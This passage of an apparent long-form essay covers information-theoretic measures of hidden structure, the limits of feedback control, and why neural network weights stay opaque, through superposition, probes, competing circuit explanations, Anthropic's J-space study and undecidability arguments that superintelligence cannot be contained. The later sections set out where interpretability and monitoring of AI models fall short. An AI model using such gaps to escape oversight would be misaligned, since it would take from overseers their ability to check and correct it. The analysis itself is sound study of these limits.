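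| Random insertion | 1.522 bits | 1.246 bits | 0.276 bits |

Working out the random insertion process's past from its future requires storing 1.846 bits, more than predicting its future from its past does. Excess entropy does not reveal this difference because it is the same in both directions.

### How long the state can stay hidden

Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield (2009), in *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes*, called a process k-cryptic if an observer who sees all its outputs from a given moment onward can always work out its state k steps after that moment. The even process is 0-cryptic and the golden mean process is 1-cryptic. They constructed examples for every higher k, and also a three-state "Nemo process" that is not k-cryptic for any finite k.

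The Nemo process moves around a loop of states, from A to B to C and back to A. It can also stay in A, which always prints a 1. The step from C to A can print either 0 or 1, and the other steps print 0. An observer who starts watching partway through and sees a 1 knows that the process is now in A and can follow its state from then on. Until the first 1, the observer may be unsure of the state, and a run of 0s can be any length.

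Mahoney and colleagues called the existence of such processes "rather sobering" and read it as a statement about the impossibility of extracting state information. The practical obstacle is small in this example. If the process chooses between its options with equal odds, a run of 0s becomes a quarter as likely with every three extra symbols, so the latecomer will almost certainly know the state soon, but he cannot say in advance by when. A harder problem is that Mahoney and colleagues knew of no finite method for calculating k for an arbitrary process.

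### The case against excess entropy

By 2009, researchers had used excess entropy to look for organisation in chaotic systems, magnetic materials, nervous systems and language. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) argued that several fields had confused excess entropy with the information that a system stores, which is its statistical complexity. Excess entropy never exceeds statistical complexity and can be arbitrarily small in comparison, so an analyst who relies on it may conclude that a process is more random and less structured than it is.

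The gap can be large when 0s are rare in the golden mean process. If a 0 follows a 1 only 1 per cent of the time, the process stores 0.080 bits but its past and future share only 0.00014 bits, so more than 99 per cent of the stored information is hidden.

The amount stored can also be large. A machine might toss a coin whose chance of heads depends very slightly on the last ten results. Each of the 1,024 possible runs of ten gives a different chance of heads, between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent, so each is a separate causal state. The machine therefore stores almost exactly 10 bits, but its past and future share less than 0.00003 bits.

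This second example also counts in favour of excess entropy. Someone who ignored the past and gave every toss even odds would predict almost as well as someone who stored all 10 bits. Statistical complexity counts a distinction between histories in full, however little it affects the future. Excess entropy therefore understates, sometimes badly, what a perfect predictor must remember, but it correctly measures how much the past helps with prediction. The criticism in *Time's Barbed Arrow* applies to using excess entropy to infer a system's internal structure.

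Ellison and colleagues found that estimates of excess entropy from data can converge so slowly, even for simple processes, that an accurate figure cannot be obtained in practice. This happens with the even process, although its outputs conceal none of its state. The researchers concluded that slow convergence casts doubt on many published uses of excess entropy. They instead found the causal states for the sequence read forwards and backwards, then calculated the mutual information between the two sets. This gives an exact answer for a known process, but someone who has only a record of the outputs must still estimate the probabilities first.

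Ellison and colleagues, like Crutchfield and colleagues, add up the information hidden in both directions of time, so they give the golden mean process a crypticity of 1.333 bits, twice the figure above. Both papers compare building a model to breaking a code. The comparison is loose, because a codebreaker who has read every earlier message may still lack the key, while an observer who knows a process's statistics and has watched it from the beginning knows its causal state.

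A real box can hide more than its crypticity. Causal states are groups of output histories, so crypticity also leaves out anything inside the box that never affects the outputs. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) extended the definition to models with more states than they need, by counting the state information that a model shares with past outputs but does not pass on to future ones. Even this version does not count a part that never affects the outputs if that part also shares no information with past outputs.

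### Dividing up joint information

An observer of several outputs has to allow for information that the outputs carry only jointly. An older measure, the co-information, adds the information that two sources X and Y each provide about a target T and subtracts the information they provide together. It is 1 bit if both sources are copies of a one-bit target, and −1 bit if the target is X xor Y. If the target contains one bit of each kind, the two values cancel and the co-information is zero, as it is when the sources are unrelated to the target.

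Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed to separate the two effects. In their partial information decomposition, redundancy (R) is what either source provides alone, unique information (U) is what only one of them provides, and synergy (Syn) is what they provide only together. The parts must satisfy three equations:

I(X; T) = R + Uₓ

I(Y; T) = R + Uᵧ

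I(X, Y; T) = R + Uₓ + Uᵧ + Syn.

In the xor example, the first two totals are zero. If no part can be negative, R and both unique parts must be zero, so the whole bit is synergy. In general, three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so the decomposition needs a separate definition of one part, and Williams and Beer chose to define redundancy.

For each possible value of the target, their measure finds the source that provides the least information about that value, and then averages these minimums. One of their examples amounts to a machine in which a fuse, a pump or a valve has failed, with equal probability. One test shows whether it was the pump, and another shows whether it was the valve. If the pump failed, the first test identifies it and provides 1.585 bits, while the second only rules out the valve and provides 0.585. The minimum is also 0.585 bits for the other two faults,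 so the redundancy is 0.585 bits. Each test provides 0.918 bits on average, which leaves 0.333 bits of unique information each. Together the tests identify the fault, which takes 1.585 bits, so the remaining 0.333 bits are synergy.

### The dispute over redundancy

Critics soon found that this measure can report redundancy between sources that have nothing in common. Suppose the sources are two independent coin tosses and the target records both. Each source provides 1 bit about every possible value of the target, so the minimum is always 1 bit, and Williams and Beer's measure gives 1 bit of redundancy. But one source gives only the first toss and the other only the second. As Liardi and colleagues recount, Harder and colleagues objected that the measure compares amounts of information, whether or not it is the same information. They proposed an identity rule, under which the redundancy when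 the target copies the sources must equal the mutual information between them, which is zero here.

Rauh and colleagues proved in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) that, with three sources, no decomposition can satisfy both the identity rule and Williams and Beer's axioms while keeping every part non-negative. Their counterexample again uses xor, with sources X, Y and X xor Y and a target that records all three. Any two of these bits determine the third, so the target contains only 2 bits. Each source shares its 1 bit with the other two taken together. Under the identity rule, no two single sources share anything, so these shared bits are three separate parts and add up to 3 bits. Some other part must then be negative to bring the total back to 2.

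*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves a conflict that does not depend on the identity rule, which not everyone accepts. The parts of a decomposition cannot all be non-negative, stay the same when someone relabels the outcomes, and obey a chain rule for the target, although ordinary mutual information has all three properties. Under the chain rule, the redundancy about a two-part target equals the redundancy about one part plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known.

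Liardi and colleagues explain the problem with the chain rule using two coin tosses, where the redundancy depends on which part of the target one takes first. The sources are the tosses X and Y, and the target records X and Z, where Z is X xor Y. If one takes Z first, neither source alone provides any information about it, so the redundancy is zero. Once Z is known, X and Y determine each other, so both provide the same 1 bit about X, and the total redundancy is 1 bit. If one takes X first, Y provides no information about it, so the redundancy is zero. Once X is known, the source X provides nothing more about Z, so the total redundancy is still zero.

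This argument needs only Williams and Beer's own axioms, which require that the order of the sources does not matter, that the redundancy of a single source equals its mutual information with the target, and that adding a source never increases redundancy. Without the chain rule, an analyst cannot study a complicated target piece by piece and add up the results. Keeping the rule means giving up the third axiom and accepting negative redundancy, which its supporters interpret as misinformation.

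Liardi and colleagues counted at least 19 approaches by March 2026 and found no consensus among researchers. They checked 19 measures against the proposed properties. Only two satisfy the chain rule, and both allow negative redundancy. Only three keep every part non-negative with three or more sources, and all three can give positive redundancy for two independent coin tosses. The measure that satisfies the most properties works only for two sources.

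They advise researchers to decide what independent sources ought to provide, and whether a negative part would make sense for their question, before choosing a measure. The choice can change the result. For a target that records two independent tosses, Williams and Beer's measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. Thirteen of the 19 measures give no redundancy, and the three equations then make both bits unique. Redundancy minus synergy is zero in both cases because it equals the co-information, which does not depend on how redundancy is defined.

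## 2000 to 2010: how many bits a controller needs

Shannon gave observation a unit, the bit, in 1948, but control had no agreed equivalent for another half-century. Ashby had shown that a regulator can remove no more uncertainty than the amount of information its responses carry about the disturbance, and Kalman had asked in 1960 whether control could be tied to Shannon's rate of information. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits the first entropy-based analysis of feedback control to Weidemann, who treated a sensor and actuator together as a device that transforms information. Around 2000, physicists worked out how much a single observation of a system can help a controller, and control engineers worked out how many bits per second it takes to stabilize an unstable system.

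### What one look is worth

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, considered a system that starts in state X. A controller takes an action C, and the system moves to a new state X′. They measured the controller's success by the fall in entropy, H(X) − H(X′), because a system that stays near its target has few likely states. In open-loop control, the action does not depend on the state, as with a handbrake. In closed-loop control, or feedback, a sensor reading influences the action. They proved that

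H(X) − H(X′) ≤ G + I(X; C).

Here G is the greatest entropy reduction a fixed action can achieve, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state and the action. They called feedback "a zero sum game", in which each bit of information removes at most one extra bit of entropy.

A later paper, Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gives a short proof. Once the controller has chosen an action c, the uncertainty about the starting state is H(X | c). A fixed action can lower this uncertainty by at most G, so averaging over the actions gives H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − G. Not knowing the action can't make the final state less uncertain on average, so H(X′) is also at least H(X | C) − G. Entropy therefore falls by at most H(X) − H(X | C) + G, where the first two terms are the mutual information between the starting state and the action.

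Their example is a single bit that a controller can either leave alone or flip. Suppose 0 and 1 are equally likely and the target is 0. Neither action alone reduces the uncertainty, so G is zero. A controller with a perfect sensor flips the bit only when it is 1, and so uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it supplies 0.53 bits and the final state is wrong equally often, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. The controller has again removed exactly as many bits of entropy as the sensor supplied of information. If the controller could also reset the bit to 0 whatever its value, G would be 1 bit and it would need no sensor.

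A controller can also waste information. If the bit starts at 1 only 10 per cent of the time, the same sensor supplies 0.21 bits, but a controller that always trusts it leaves the bit wrong 10 per cent of the time, as before. Entropy can also be low when the controller fails every time. If the sensor is always wrong, the controller always sets the bit to 1 instead of 0.

The slogan about one bit for one bit can mislead because G is the largest reduction over all starting probabilities, as the 2004 paper makes explicit. Suppose that in the lamp box, button A clears the second bit if the lamp is dark and does nothing if it is lit, while button B flips the first bit and then does what A does. With all four states equally likely, pressing either button without looking removes only half a bit. An operator who presses A when the lamp is dark and B when it is lit always ends in 00, which removes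 2 bits. One bit from the lamp therefore improves the result by 1.5 bits. The theorem still holds, because button A removes a full bit when the box is known to be dark, so G is 1.

*Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) extended the entropy calculation to controllers that act repeatedly. It found that each measurement reduces the entropy further only through information not already obtained from earlier measurements. Overlapping measurements therefore reduce entropy no more than independent ones, and usually less.

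Touchette and Lloyd also applied their bound to a chaotic system, the logistic map, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x). When r is 3.7825, a small uncertainty about x grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average, which adds 0.59 bits of entropy. The controller could only make small changes to r, and these left the map chaotic, so G was about −0.59. To stop the entropy from rising, the controller needed 0.59 bits of new information at every step, which meant measuring x about 1.5 times as finely as x was to be controlled. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, a controller whose sensor rounded x to a grid came close to this limit, while one whose sensor added random noise did noticeably worse.

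### The data-rate theorem

Engineers met the same problem when they connected sensors to controllers over digital networks. Tatikonda (2000), in *Control under communication constraints*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Sanjoy Mitter at MIT, is an early treatment. The simplest version has one variable:

x(t + 1) = λ x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

The growth factor λ is greater than 1, so any deviation from zero grows unless the control input u corrects it. The disturbance w can take any value between −Ω/2 and Ω/2. A sensor measures x exactly but can send the controller only R bits per step.

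Suppose the controller knows that x lies in an interval of width Δ. The sensor and controller divide this interval into 2ᴿ equal parts, and the sensor sends the number of the part that contains x. The controller's uncertainty shrinks to Δ/2ᴿ. The system then multiplies it by λ, and the disturbance adds Ω. The control input can shift the interval back to the centre but cannot make it narrower. The new width is therefore

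Δ(t + 1) = (λ/2ᴿ) Δ(t) + Ω.

The width stays bounded only if λ < 2ᴿ, which is equivalent to R > log₂ λ. It then settles at Ω/(1 − λ/2ᴿ).

| Growth factor | Bits per step | Width multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | settles at 4Ω |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | grows by Ω every step |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | grows about 58 times in ten steps, even without disturbances |
| 3 | 2 | 0.75 | settles at 4Ω |

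Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, show that a simple scheme is enough for the first case. With Ω = 1, the sensor reports only whether x is positive. The controller subtracts 1.5 if x is positive and adds 1.5 otherwise. If x starts at zero, it stays between −2 and 2 forever.

A better code cannot lower the threshold. In t steps the link can deliver at most 2ᴿᵗ different series of messages, so a controller that follows a fixed rule can produce at most 2ᴿᵗ different series of inputs. If the starting value could lie anywhere in an interval of width 1, the controller must use the same inputs for some pair of starting values at least about 1/2ᴿᵗ apart. Those inputs shift both values equally, so the gap between them grows by a factor of λᵗ, to at least about (λ/2ᴿ)ᵗ. With a growth factor of 3 and 1 bit per step, this lower bound is again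 about 58 after ten steps.

For a system with several variables, the growth factors are the sizes of the eigenvalues of its matrix A, which describe how much A stretches or shrinks the state in its natural directions. The data-rate theorem states that a controller can stabilise the system only if

R > the sum of log₂ |λᵢ| over all eigenvalues with |λᵢ| > 1.

A system with growth factors of 3, 2 and 0.5 needs more than 1.585 + 1 = 2.585 bits per step. The third variable adds nothing because it shrinks without control. Sending 13 bits every five steps, or 2.6 per step, would be just enough.

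*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) recounts how various authors proved the theorem under different assumptions. Girish Nair and Robin Evans proved a version for noisy systems in which the mean square of the state must stay finite. The fixed grid above doesn't work if random disturbances have no upper limit, because a large disturbance can push x outside the grid. The sensor and controller then have to widen the grid until it contains x again.

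The threshold can be too high if the disturbances follow a pattern. Sahai and Mitter give the example of a system with a growth factor of 4 whose disturbances are always +1 or −1. The formula requires more than 2 bits per step, but 1 bit is enough to report which disturbance occurred, and the controller can then cancel it completely. Ashby's general could make the same kind of saving by looking for constraint in the enemy's movements.

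### When the link loses messages

The Shannon capacity of a noisy link is the highest rate at which a sender can send messages with as few errors as desired, if the receiver can wait long enough. A controller can't accept long delays, because the system's state keeps growing in the meantime.

Sahai and Mitter demonstrated the difference with a link that can carry any number to unlimited precision but loses half its messages at random. Its Shannon capacity is infinite. They used it to control a system with a growth factor of 1.5. The controller's best policy is to cancel the whole state whenever a message arrives and otherwise do nothing. A run of ten losses has a chance of about 1 in 1,000, but it multiplies an early disturbance by 58 and its square by more than 3,300. Each extra loss halves the probability but multiplies the squared error by 1.5² = 2.25, so the contribution to the mean square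 grows by a factor of 1.125 and the mean square has no limit. The average size of x stays finite because each extra loss multiplies its contribution by only 1.5/2 = 0.75.

Watching such a system is easier than controlling it. If another controller with a reliable link has already stabilised the system, an outside monitor that receives readings over the lossy link can use each reading as its estimate and guess zero when one is missing. Its mean squared error stays finite because a mistaken estimate does not affect what the system does next.

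Anytime capacity is Sahai and Mitter's measure of whether a link is good enough for control. They considered a receiver that keeps revising its estimates of all past messages. A link has anytime reliability α at a given rate if, at every moment and for every delay d, the chance of any error in the receiver's estimates of messages at least d steps old is at most K · 2⁻ᵅᵈ, where K is a constant. The anytime capacity for α is the highest rate at which the link can achieve this.

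Keeping the average of |x| to the power η finite requires a rate of about log₂ λ, by the data-rate theorem, and a reliability of about η log₂ λ. The reliability is needed because an error left uncorrected for d steps displaces the system by roughly λᵈ, so its probability has to fall fast enough with d to offset λ to the power ηd. With a growth factor of 1.5, keeping the mean square finite (η = 2) requires a reliability above 1.17. The lossy link has a reliability of only 1, because the chance of a run of losses halves with each step. That is enough to keep the average size finite (η = 1), which requires 0.585.

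Sahai and Mitter proved that a controller needs this reliability by showing how to use a working controller to send messages. The sender simulates the unstable system and encodes a message as a series of disturbances to it. The controller must counteract these disturbances to keep the system stable, so a receiver with a copy of the controller can work out the message from the control inputs. The effect of a disturbance grows at every step, so the controller cannot leave an old error uncorrected for long without losing control. Sahai and Mitter also proved that slightly more than the required rate and reliability is sufficient if the sensor can see what the controller has received.

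Shannon capacity is still the right measure for a link with Gaussian noise and limited signal power, and also when very large deviations only need to be rare and no particular average has to stay finite. But a system with several unstable variables can need a different reliability for each one, so no single number is enough to judge whether a link is adequate.

### What time adds to Ashby's law

Touchette and Lloyd's bound closely matches the entropy form of the law of requisite variety if we take the disturbance as the starting state and the outcome as the final state. Ashby assumed that a fixed response leaves the outcome at least as uncertain as the disturbance, which makes G zero. His correction for tables in which each outcome occurs k times per column also fits the bound, because a fixed response can then remove up to log₂ k bits. Touchette and Lloyd replaced these cases with one term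 that applies to any set of actions.

The data-rate theorem applies to a system that carries its errors forward, whereas every play in Ashby's game starts afresh. With a growth factor of 3 and 1 bit per step, the controller falls only 0.585 bits short at each step, but the shortfalls accumulate. An unstable system whose controller gets too little information therefore eventually escapes control, while a regulator in Ashby's game only does permanently worse than it could. This difference matters to people who have limited attention for supervising AI agents.

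Unlike Ashby's law, the theorem also guarantees that every rate above the threshold is enough, because the input to a linear system can shift the state by any amount. This requires strong enough actuators. If the input has a maximum strength, as in Kalman's example of limited inputs, the controller must keep the state within a fixed range. Sahai and Mitter showed that the link must then be able to deliver messages with no errors at all after some finite delay.

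A known, fixed delay does not change the required rate, but it can allow much larger swings in the state. In Sahai and Mitter's analysis, each extra step of delay multiplies the bound on the state by the growth factor. With a growth factor of 1.5, ten extra steps make the bound 58 times larger. The system is still stable in the mathematical sense, but few real machines could tolerate such swings.

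### Precision and noise

Stability is a low standard, since a system can stay within bounds and still be too erratic to use. The data-rate theorem also sets no positive minimum data rate for a noisy system that settles by itself. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, derived a limit that covers these cases. A controller that keeps a system in a steady spread of states needs information at least as fast as the system's entropy would begin to rise if the controller were switched off.

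One of their examples is a bit that flips at random at an average rate of γ. To keep it at 0 for a fraction ρ of the time, a controller needs at least

(2ρ − 1) γ log₂ [ρ/(1 − ρ)]

bits per unit of time. If the bit flips once a second on average, keeping it correct 70 per cent of the time takes at least 0.49 bits per second, while 99 per cent takes at least 6.5. Keeping it correct all the time would take an unlimited rate. The controller that needs the least information sometimes flips a correct bit, about 0.43 times per second in the 70 per cent case. Avoiding such mistakes would require it to distinguish the two states more sharply, which takes more information than the improvement is worth.

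### What the controller must already know

The data-rate theorem assumes that the controller knows the system's equations. The sensor and controller both use the growth factor to calculate the next interval, and they must get the same result for the controller to interpret the next message correctly. If they know only that the growth factor is between 1.9 and 2.1, a state of exactly 100 could become anything from 190 to 210, so uncertainty about the mechanism becomes uncertainty about the state even with a perfect sensor. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derived limits that depend on both how unstable the system is and how uncertain its parameters are. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) showed that a controller can stabilize a system with a finite number of bits even when the growth factor varies unpredictably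 with no upper limit.

The other main assumption is that the system is linear. Near an equilibrium, an engineer can approximate a nonlinear system by a linear one and use the linear system's eigenvalues to find the minimum rate needed to stay there. But according to *Invariance Properties*, keeping a nonlinear system at a point, keeping it within a region and stabilising it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems. For linear systems, similar methods solve all three. Touchette and Lloyd's bound applies to nonlinear systems, but calculating G requires knowing what every available action does to every possible state.

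Someone who doesn't know a system's mechanism therefore gets less from these theorems than an engineer who knows it. The minimum rates still apply, because ignorance of the mechanism cannot reduce the information that control requires. But he cannot calculate these rates without the growth factors, and the schemes that achieve these rates also require them. He has to learn the mechanism from the same limited stream of readings needed for control, while any instability magnifies his mistakes.

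## Since 2020: why access to the weights leaves a network opaque

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Someone with white-box access can read them, run the network on any input, and record every activation, the number that each artificial neuron produces. Moore's experimenter had to work out a closed box's table and state from tests. An observer with white-box access has both from the start, but may still not know what the network would do with an untried input or why it gave a particular answer.

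A much smaller program can have the same problem. Suppose it scrambles whatever password a user types, compares the result with a stored number, and opens a door if they match. Anyone who reads the code can see the stored number and check any password instantly. But if the scrambling is good, they can find the right password only by trying one after another. Shannon's measures don't reflect this difficulty because they are defined for an observer who can carry out any calculation. If only one password works, someone who has read the code has no uncertainty about the password by Shannon's measure.

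### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the all-powerful observer with a chosen set of predictors, V. This might be all linear rules, or all neural networks of a certain size. Each predictor f sees X and assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the score of the best predictor available:

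H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) for any f in V.

Usable information is the amount by which seeing X improves that score:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y) is the best score without X. The definition requires that the observer can always ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

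The xor of two coin tosses X and Y, which the tosses determine only jointly, is a small example. Let V contain the predictors that multiply each toss by a weight, add the results and convert the sum into a probability. The best of them always gives even odds, so the tosses provide no usable information about their xor, although they provide 1 bit of mutual information. If the predictors also receive the product XY as a third input, they can get arbitrarily close to certainty, because X xor Y = X + Y − 2XY, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

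The multiplication added no information in Shannon's sense, so the data-processing inequality still holds for mutual information. But processing can increase usable information. In Xu and colleagues' example, decryption raises the information a reader can use from almost nothing to everything in the message. X may also provide far more usable information about Y than Y does about X, because some functions, like the one that scrambles the password, are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

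Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to measure when the data have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues proved a limit on the estimation error that depends on the number of samples and the complexity of V. But a figure for usable information is meaningful only if V is specified, just as Ashby sometimes had to specify the observer when he gave a figure for variety.

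### Randomness, structure and epiplexity

A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. If it stretches 256 bits into a million, there are at most 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed until one matched what they had seen. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, for an observer limited to efficient computation, the entropy of such a string is almost its full length. Their theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

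All that apparent entropy contains nothing an efficient observer can learn. Finzi and colleagues therefore separated randomness from learnable structure, which they call epiplexity. Among the programs that assign probabilities to data X within a time limit T, they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X).

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy. Both are low for a string of alternating 0s and 1s. Pseudorandom output has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

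The researchers illustrated the difference with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change according to their own value and their two neighbours'. There are only 256 possible rules, so 8 bits specify any of them. The researchers trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 updates. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15 but made no progress on rule 30. They improved slowly on rule 54 as they received more computing power, which indicates high epiplexity. An observer with unlimited time would find all three rules equally easy.

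The order of the data also mattered. Models that saw a chess game's final position before its moves learned more structure than models that saw the moves first, but only when they had enough computing power. The researchers suggest that reconstructing the moves from the final position requires a better understanding of the board.

These figures are estimates. The simplest method measures the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. It usually gives a figure several times larger than a more rigorous method does, though the two tend to rank data sets similarly. The theory guarantees only that the epiplexity of some data grows with the logarithm of their length, but for some natural data it seems to grow much faster.

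Epiplexity, a measure from Finzi and colleagues, helps explain how a short recipe can produce an opaque network. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and a simple training algorithm, without any human games, yet its weights take up megabytes. By older measures, those weights contain little information beyond the rules and the algorithm. Epiplexity instead measures what a learner with limited computing power has to store. It shows how much structure a network took from its data, but not how easily anyone could find that structure in its weights.

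### More features than neurons

In interpretability research, a feature is a property that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Networks use distributed representations, in which one feature affects many neurons and one neuron responds to many features. This makes them harder to read than if each feature had its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studies one cause of distributed representations in small artificial networks. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, which the paper calls superposition.

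Their network compresses the feature values x into a smaller number of hidden values h, and then tries to restore them:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there are three features and two hidden neurons, b is zero, and W arranges the features like three evenly spaced spokes of a wheel. Feature 1 points along (1, 0), feature 2 along (−0.5, 0.87) and feature 3 along (−0.5, −0.87). If an active feature has the value 1, the network gives these results:

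| Active features | Hidden neurons | Restored values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network restores it perfectly, because the interference with the other two is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are active, the network restores each at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the rest of the network receives the same input as if none were active.

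Superposition helps only when features are rarely active together. If each is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, fewer than one input in 100 has more than one active feature. The average squared error is then about 0.004, compared with about 0.048 for a network that gives two features a neuron each and always guesses the average for the third. If each feature is active half the time, the error is 0.56 with superposition and 0.25 with separate neurons. Elhage and colleagues saw the same shift in trained networks. When features were common, the two most important ones each had their own dimension and the others had none, but as features became rarer, the networks began to store more of them in superposition.

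An observer who looks at one neuron at a time will be misled. In the example, the first hidden neuron has the value −0.5 for both feature 2 and feature 3. Anyone who knows the three directions can tell the two features apart by reading both neurons together. The matrix W gives the directions here because the researcher chose the features. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers have to infer both the features and their directions.

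Later studies have mostly refined this account. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) made all features equally important and distinguished partial representation, where some features overlap and the network drops others, from full representation, where it keeps them all. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to measure superposition beyond toy models. These are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list, and the measurement depends on how well they have found the network's features. Training networks without superposition would avoid this problem, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, reports that this has proved difficult and may need far more computing power than is now available.

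### What a probe shows

A probe is a small predictor that a researcher trains on a network's activations. To look for a representation of truth, for example, they might record the activations for sentences they have labelled true or false, fit the probe to some of them and test it on the rest. The probe's score estimates usable information, with V as the set of probes the researcher was willing to consider.

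People cite such scores as evidence that information is present in a network, that it is easy to read, or that the network uses it. The first claim is the weakest. The network computes its activations from the input, so by the data-processing inequality the activations cannot contain more information about a label than the input does. If different inputs always produce different activations, the activations contain all of that information, even in an untrained network with random weights.

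Whether information is easy to read depends on the probe. A linear probe can learn nothing about the xor of two stored bits, while a probe with a hidden layer can predict it perfectly. But the second probe may have computed the xor itself, so its success does not show that the network did. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information but low usable information. A simple probe's success is therefore better evidence that the network represents a property explicitly, but its failure does not show that the information is missing.

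A probe's perfect score does not show that the network uses the information the probe found. Suppose a network stores two bits in separate neurons and its output always copies the first. A probe can read the second bit without error, even though that bit has no effect on the output. A researcher can discover this by changing the second neuron's value and seeing that the output stays the same. In a larger network, such a change may create a combination of activations that no real input would produce, so the network's response may not be typical. A probe can also give the same reading for internal states that the network treats differently, so testers who rely on it can miss the difference.

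### More than one explanation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to go beyond probes and recover the algorithm a network follows. Under the strict definition used in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a valid explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a continuous causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. Several incompatible explanations might still meet these requirements.

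*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this on Boolean functions and networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Each explanation specified an algorithm and where in the network it runs, and more than one often passed the usual tests. Different parts of the network, called circuits, could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms could also match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

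Redundancy can easily lead researchers to different explanations of the same network. Suppose a network contains two copies of a circuit and gives the right answer if either works. A researcher who deletes everything except copy A will find that A explains the behaviour, and a colleague who keeps only copy B will find the same about B. Deleting each copy in turn would reveal the redundancy, but a larger network has too many combinations of parts to test them all.

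If two explanations make the same predictions about the planned changes, either can be used to predict or change a network's behaviour. But such an explanation is not enough to show that the network will never do something, because a circuit that accounts for every tested answer may not be the only one that can produce the behaviour.

Stronger assumptions can narrow the choice, as a limit on the number of states did for Moore. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) found that trained toy models use nearly all of their capacity. If they use all of it, their features must fall into groups, each with a balanced arrangement like the three spokes above, and a researcher can then identify the geometry. This result is limited to toy models and to how they arrange their features, and it doesn't identify the algorithm that uses those features.

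### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for concepts that a model is ready to express, whether or not it does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the matrix that records how much each output would change if each activation changed slightly. The lens averages these effects over many contexts to find which words an activation tends to produce. It therefore measures causal influence, which an ordinary probe does not.

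Gurnee and colleagues called the resulting set of representations the J-space and compared it to the brain's global workspace. In global workspace theory, a small set of contents is available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing remains automatic. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), places the J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the J-space had all five properties the researchers considered.

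If the comparison is right, a model could report only a small part of its processing, even if its answers were honest. The lens also misses some effects because it averages over contexts. For example, an activation might make the word "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half. Its average effect would be zero, although it would affect every answer. Like the linear tests of nonlinear systems, a Jacobian also describes only the effects of small changes.

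Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the workspace theory, so they are well placed to judge the comparison. Anthropic invited their commentary, which they wrote while exchanging questions with Lindsey. The report was still changing at the time, partly in response to them. Their commentary is expert opinion, not an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example on an open model, and concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

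### What undecidability rules out

Some writers argue that no amount of inspection could establish that an advanced AI system is safe. They usually rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which is about properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check.

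Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this kind of reasoning to harm. Turing had proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If we take any program, assume it is harmless, and add a final instruction that harms people, the new program does harm exactly when the original stops. A perfect detector of harmful programs would therefore solve Turing's problem. Alfonseca and colleagues then assumed that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, and concluded that nobody can compute whether to let it act.

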